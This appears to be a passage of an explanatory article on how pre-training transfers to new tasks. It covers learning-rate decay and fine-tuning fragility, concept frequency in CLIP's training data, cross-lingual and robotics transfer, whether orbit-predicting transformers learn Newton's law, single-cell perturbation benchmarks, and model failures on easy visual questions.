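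Work in 2026 has mostly confirmed the effect and changed the explanation. Developers usually shrink the training steps towards the end, which is called decaying the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that this makes a model *sharper*, meaning that its loss rises faster when the weights change. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept a steady learning rate for most of its pre-training. Its sensitivity to fine-tuning stayed about the same until its developers began to lower the rate, then rose steeply. The evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Token count probably still has some effect, since Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found more damage in the ones that had trained longer.

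If learning rate decay is to blame, leaving it out should help. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters without it. The base models' average benchmark scores were 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best alternative, but after fine-tuning they were 0.3 and 1.1 points better. The gains are small, but they show that the best base model is not always the best one to fine-tune.

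Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), who included some of the researchers behind the original finding, went further and penalised sharpness directly in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. At each step, their method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the slope at that point to update the original weights. In models with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Ordinary models became more fragile as pre-training continued, but models trained with this method did not, at least up to 192 billion tokens. Applying the method to a model with 1 billion parameters only in a short final stage reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

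Developers can also change how they fine-tune. Rofin and colleagues found that smaller steps preserved more of the base model's abilities at the same training loss on the new data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) replaces the usual abrupt switch from pre-training to instruction data with a gradual one. With this method, the version with the most pre-training got the best result on one instruction dataset, although it was expected to be the most damaged.

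## How far the representations reach beyond the pre-training data

A pre-trained model can beat a from-scratch baseline because it has learned general structure, such as edges or grammar, that the new task shares with the source data. It can also do so because of coverage, meaning that the source data were broad enough to include many examples like the task. Raina and colleagues' argument for random images depends on general structure, because landscapes provide no examples of elephants. A model that has seen a hundred thousand captioned elephants needs much less general structure to recognise them. The distinction matters most for tasks that are rare on the web, such as recognising an unusual disease, because coverage can't help there.

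Accuracy alone can't separate the two explanations, so researchers also examine the source data. They count how often the subjects of a test occur there and check whether accuracy follows the count. They also search for leaked copies or near copies of the test questions and retrain the model without them. Hernandez and colleagues' test for stray Python was a variation on this leakage check. Another method is to build new tasks that can't have been in the data. None of these methods is conclusive. Counts give only a correlation, and a new task may still resemble thousands of tasks in the data.

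### Counting concepts in the training images

CLIP, an image model that learns from captions, can sort photographs into classes without labelled examples. A program compares each photograph with captions such as "a photo of an ocarina" and picks the caption whose features match best. Developers call this zero-shot classification, which suggests that the classes are new to the model. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is true in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*.

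The researchers listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects but also scenes and activities, and searched for them in five collections of captioned images, the largest with 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the concept and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of 10 CLIP models and the quality of pictures from 24 image generators.

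In every comparison, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For accuracy this means

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ f,

where f is the number of matching pairs. Suppose b is 10 percentage points and CLIP names a concept correctly 40% of the time after 1,000 pairs. It would then need 10,000 pairs to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The web is a poor source of those extra pairs, since more than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every collection. Collections that different people had built in different ways also tended to lack the same concepts.

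Leaked images could have produced this pattern, because a common concept is more likely to have near copies of its test images in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues therefore deleted the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million and repeated the analysis with a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply, but the straight line remained, so near copies did not explain the trend. In the example above, removing a quarter of the pairs at random would lower accuracy by only about 1.2 points, so most of the fall probably came from removing the images most similar to the test set.

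The researchers also built a new test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, with 130,000 hand-checked images. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap narrowed among the stronger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

This is good evidence that coverage explains much of CLIP's success at naming things, but weaker evidence about its representation of images, because the test also requires the model to have learned the names. A model that was never trained on the word "ocarina" can't match it to the instrument, however well it represents the picture. A linear probe trained on a few labelled pictures of ocarinas would measure the representation separately. Features learned from images alone also depend on coverage, as Siméoni and colleagues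 found when they varied DINOv3's training images.

### New combinations of familiar objects

A model that learns each object separately and can combine them doesn't need a training example of every possible scene. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested this with the same counting method in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025). They took two standard sets of captioned photographs and kept only the examples whose objects each occurred in CLIP's training data but never all together. When the task was to find the photograph that matches a caption, 17% to 44% of the examples qualified. CLIP put the right photograph among its first ten choices about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones.

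The researchers could predict the success rate from the geometric mean of the objects' separate counts:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

If bicycles occur a million times and accordions 100 times, the geometric mean for a photograph of both is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000. Raising the mean to 100,000 would take 9,900 more photographs of accordions or 99 million more of bicycles. Improving a model therefore takes fewer new photographs if they show rare objects, so Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing the data.

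This is real generalisation, but it is limited. A model can find a photograph with a bicycle and an accordion just by detecting both objects. It doesn't need to represent how they are related, as it would to distinguish a man carrying a dog from a dog carrying a man. Wiedemer and colleagues expect that matching several attributes to several objects may be less predictable.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence* reached a less favourable result with artificial images, each showing an ImageNet object together with something else. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), to give the title in full, measures how often two concepts a and b share a caption compared with chance:

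PMI = ln [P(a and b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If cats and sofas each appear in 1% of captions and both appear in 0.1%, they appear together ten times as often as chance predicts, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 10, or about 2.3. CLIP's accuracy on the main object correlated almost perfectly with PMI (r = 0.99), and was 18 points higher when the accompanying object was a usual one than when it was unusual. Larger models narrowed this gap only a little. The two findings are compatible if CLIP can recognise objects in new combinations but still uses the objects that usually appear alongside them as clues. Those clues would mislead it more in an artificial image of a single strange pairing than in a search through ordinary photographs.

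All these studies observe models that others had trained. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (2025) intervenes in training by changing which images the model sees at each step so that they cover a wider variety of concepts. Zero-shot classification improved significantly, especially on rare concepts, so concept frequency appears to affect performance, not just correlate with it.

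### Transfer across languages and kinds of data

Transfer between languages is a stricter test of general structure, because a Hindi sentence and an Urdu sentence can mean the same thing without sharing a written character. In 2019 Telmo Pires, Eva Schlinger and Dan Garrette tested multilingual BERT, which Google had pre-trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They fine-tuned it to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script. It then labelled Hindi words with 91% accuracy, although none of its labelled training data was in the Hindi script. Transfer worked much worse between languages with different word order, such as English and Japanese.

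Shared names and loan words could still have linked the languages during pre-training. In 2020 Karthikeyan K and colleagues removed that link by replacing every English character with an invented one, then pre-trained BERT on the disguised English and either Spanish, Hindi or Russian. Training on a sentence-inference task transferred between the two languages almost as well as with ordinary English. The model must therefore have used similarities in the languages' structure, which is the kind of similarity self-taught learning needs.

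Models pre-trained on supposedly English data also do surprisingly well in other languages, in large part because the data contains text in those languages. In 2022 Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer searched the pre-training data of several well-known models and found other languages in every dataset. Non-English text often made up less than 1% of the data, but 1% of a very large collection is hundreds of millions of tokens. The models did better in languages that appeared more often.

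Pre-training on text evidently gives a model a good starting point for learning other kinds of data, but not features that are ready to use unchanged. In 2021 Kevin Lu and colleagues froze almost all of GPT-2 and trained only a few small parts of it on images, protein sequences and simple computations. They reported results comparable to training the whole network on each task. Later that year, Danielle Rothermel and colleagues found that this result depended on a badly tuned learning rate. With better tuning, the text model matched or beat training from scratch only when they fine-tuned all of it.

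Robots need far more demonstrations than anyone has recorded, so web data would be especially useful in robotics. For *RT-2* (2023), Brianna Zitkovich and colleagues at Google DeepMind took models pre-trained on images and text from the web and fine-tuned them on robot demonstrations, writing each arm movement as a series of tokens. In situations the demonstrations did not cover, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier, smaller model that had learned mainly from robot data. Size may explain some of that gap, but a version with the same architecture and no pre-training did very poorly. The web data improved the robot's ability to recognise things and understand instructions, but did not teach the arm any movements beyond those in the demonstrations. V-JEPA 2 also needed robot recordings before it could plan an arm's movements.

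### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model's success on new inputs doesn't show what it has learned about the process behind them. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shape of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton found the law of force that explains that shape and applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned that law.

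They simulated 10 million sequences, each tracking the planets of one invented solar system, and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

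where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. If the model had organised its knowledge around this law, a few examples should have been enough.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the forces poorly. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the same program was run on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

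The team also designed a more general test. In a small example, an agent moves along a line with five positions, and the model learns to predict its next move (left, right or stay). The researchers then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few examples, and repeat this with many labellings. A model that has learned the positions should give any two sequences the same label if they end in the same place, and often different labels if they don't.

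On the line, pre-training raised an LSTM's score for treating the same position alike from 0.46 to 0.78, and its score for telling positions apart from 0.72 to 0.92. Pre-training didn't help a transformer on the board game Othello. After pre-training on game records, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same position alike and 0.62 for telling positions apart, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 without pre-training, even though about 90% of the pre-trained transformer's preferred moves were legal.

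The training objective seems to explain this. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and a model that only has to predict a legal move gains little by telling them apart. When Vafa and colleagues asked a pre-trained model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. This is also possible in theory, since a representation can discard whatever doesn't help with the pre-training task.

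One objection to using force as the target is that the orbits give the model too little information to work it out completely. The force depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas left out distance, which the orbits do show.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, raise a more serious objection. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any two words. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the trained model could recover the true coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A model that represents positions this inaccurately can't compute distances accurately, let alone forces.

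They therefore trained a new model on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't grow as it predicted further ahead. It still did not learn forces well. That required a further change, which was to limit how much of the past the model could see. Newton's law needs only the current position r(t) and the previous one:

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + Δ² a(t),

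where Δ is the time step and a(t) is the acceleration caused by gravity. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 in units where the acceleration is also 1, with Δ = 0.2. If the planet was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), the acceleration is (−1, 0) and the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A model that sees just two positions has to compute something like a(t) to do this well, whereas a model that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue it.

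The table shows how accurately a linear probe could recover each quantity from the two kinds of model, as R².

| Positions the model could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the failure that Vafa and colleagues found is not inevitable. But the model with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing by prediction accuracy would have picked that model, which fits ellipses. The researchers obtained forces by building in the physical fact that the next state depends only on the recent past. Their task was also easier because gravity had the same strength in every simulated system. And a linear probe shows only that the features contain the force, while Vafa and colleagues ran the harder test of whether the model used it on new problems.

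### Proteins and cells

In 2020 Roshan Rao and colleagues took transformers that had learned, from protein sequences alone, to fill in hidden amino acids, and fitted a simple classifier on top using just 20 proteins of known structure. The classifier was better than a leading purpose-built method at predicting which parts of a folded protein touch each other. Zhidian Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2024, however, that such a model has mostly memorised pairs of short sequences that tend to touch, and hasn't learned the physics of how a chain folds.

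Researchers hoped for similar results with gene expression, the measure of how active each gene is in a cell. They pre-trained several models on millions of single cells and proposed using them to predict the effects of turning a gene up or down, known as a perturbation. Reliable predictions would make many experiments unnecessary. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five such models and two other deep networks with deliberately simple methods.

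In the main test, experimenters had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The crude alternative was to add the two separate effects. If a gene's activity is 5.0 normally, 5.6 when gene A is turned up and 4.8 when gene B is, the prediction for both together is

5.6 + 4.8 − 5.0 = 5.4.

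Every model had a substantially larger error than this sum, which uses none of the data on pairs. The models were also no better than a baseline that always predicts no change at finding the cases where two genes interact and the sum is wrong. For most genes, three of the models gave almost the same prediction whichever gene the experimenters had changed.

None of the models consistently beat a linear model, or even the average of the training results, at predicting the effects of perturbing genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then put the features that two of the models had learned in pre-training into the linear model. This beat the average, but it did not consistently beat a linear model with features from the small training set alone. Pre-training on perturbation experiments in a different type of cell did help consistently. Transfer worked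 when the source data showed what happens when a gene is changed. Collections of undisturbed cells contain few examples of this and mainly show which genes tend to be active together.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, which differ from the healthy cells in some of the models' training data. They had asked the models' developers to check the code, so careless use of the models is unlikely to explain their results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models. In *Systema*, plain averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

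The main reply, from Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) in *Diversity by Design*, is that common measures of prediction error reward a model for predicting the average. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. A model that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 0.02. A model that predicts all 20 changes exactly but is off by 0.2 on each of the remaining 980 genes has an error of 0.039, about twice as high, although a biologist would prefer the second model.

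Miller and colleagues developed this in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, testing 13 measures on 14 datasets and keeping those that could reliably tell a good prediction from an uninformative one. On those measures, deep models beat the average, the no-change baseline and the linear model, and sometimes beat adding the two effects. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, two of the original critics, point out a weakness in an alternative, scoring only the genes that changed most, in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (2025). This leaves out genes that stayed the same, so it can't penalise a model for predicting changes that didn't happen.

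Both sides of the scoring dispute are reasonable, but the dispute is about whether the models beat very simple rules, which is a low bar after pre-training on millions of cells. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found no model that was best across datasets and measures. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) suggests that the results are weak because the pre-trained features keep little information specific to perturbations. It also suggests that adding single-gene effects works well because many pairs of genes barely interact, leaving little for a more complex model to find.

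Training on data closer to the task has worked better. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model trained directly on many perturbation experiments, and reports that it made better predictions than models pre-trained on undisturbed cells. Simple methods also benefit from such data. A linear method in *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) separates a perturbation's general effect from the response of a particular cell type, and it beat three deep models on cell types missing from its training data.

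More surprisingly, representations learned from text can transfer to laboratory measurements. In the 2026 benchmark, two methods that describe each gene with features from a language model were among the strongest at predicting which genes respond in two of the datasets. A likely explanation is that the training text already covered these genes, since biologists have written a great deal about what individual genes do. On a third dataset, which included far more genes, a model that had learned from cells did better.

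### Failures on easy questions

Today's strongest models have learned from so much data that researchers struggle to find subjects the data doesn't cover, so newer tests vary familiar tasks instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants of each that change names, layout or details but need the same skill. The researchers keep 432 of the 544 questions private to prevent leaks. Without tools, individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

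The table shows results for four of the 18 models. A model passes a set of four questions only if it answers each one correctly in all four attempts. The last two columns give the share of sets passed in two subject areas.

| Model | Correct on one try | Sets passed | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
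| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random would pass about 61% of the sets (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The top five models averaged 85.8%, so their errors tended to fall on the same questions rather than at random.

A model should pass all four variants of a question if it has mastered the skill, and fail all four if it lacks it. But among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the sets with any error had errors on just one variant. Different models also tended to fail the same one. In a set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. That variant produced errors in 78 of 108 tries, while the other three produced 11 errors in total. Something about that variant made it hard, which suggests that the skill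 was less general than success on the other three implied.

In about 8% of the wrong answers, coverage in the pre-training data contributed to the mistake. A model either gave the original answer to a well-known riddle with a key detail changed, or accepted a false statement in the question.

Errors of visual perception were a much bigger problem, making up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position or direction (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 58% of the questions, and models made errors on those at least about twice as often as on text-only questions. AI judges assigned these causes, but two different judges agreed on 84% of cases and put the visual share at 73% and 72%. The figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

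People found the visual questions easiest and the logical ones hardest, the reverse of the models' pattern. Longer reasoning didn't close the gap. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased the share of sets it passed from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. A likely explanation is that reasoning can't recover details of an image that the model's features don't record, such as exactly where an arrow points. The weakness is shrinking, however. GPT-6.2 Astra passed about 90% of the visual sets and scored only 8 points lower on questions with images than on text alone.
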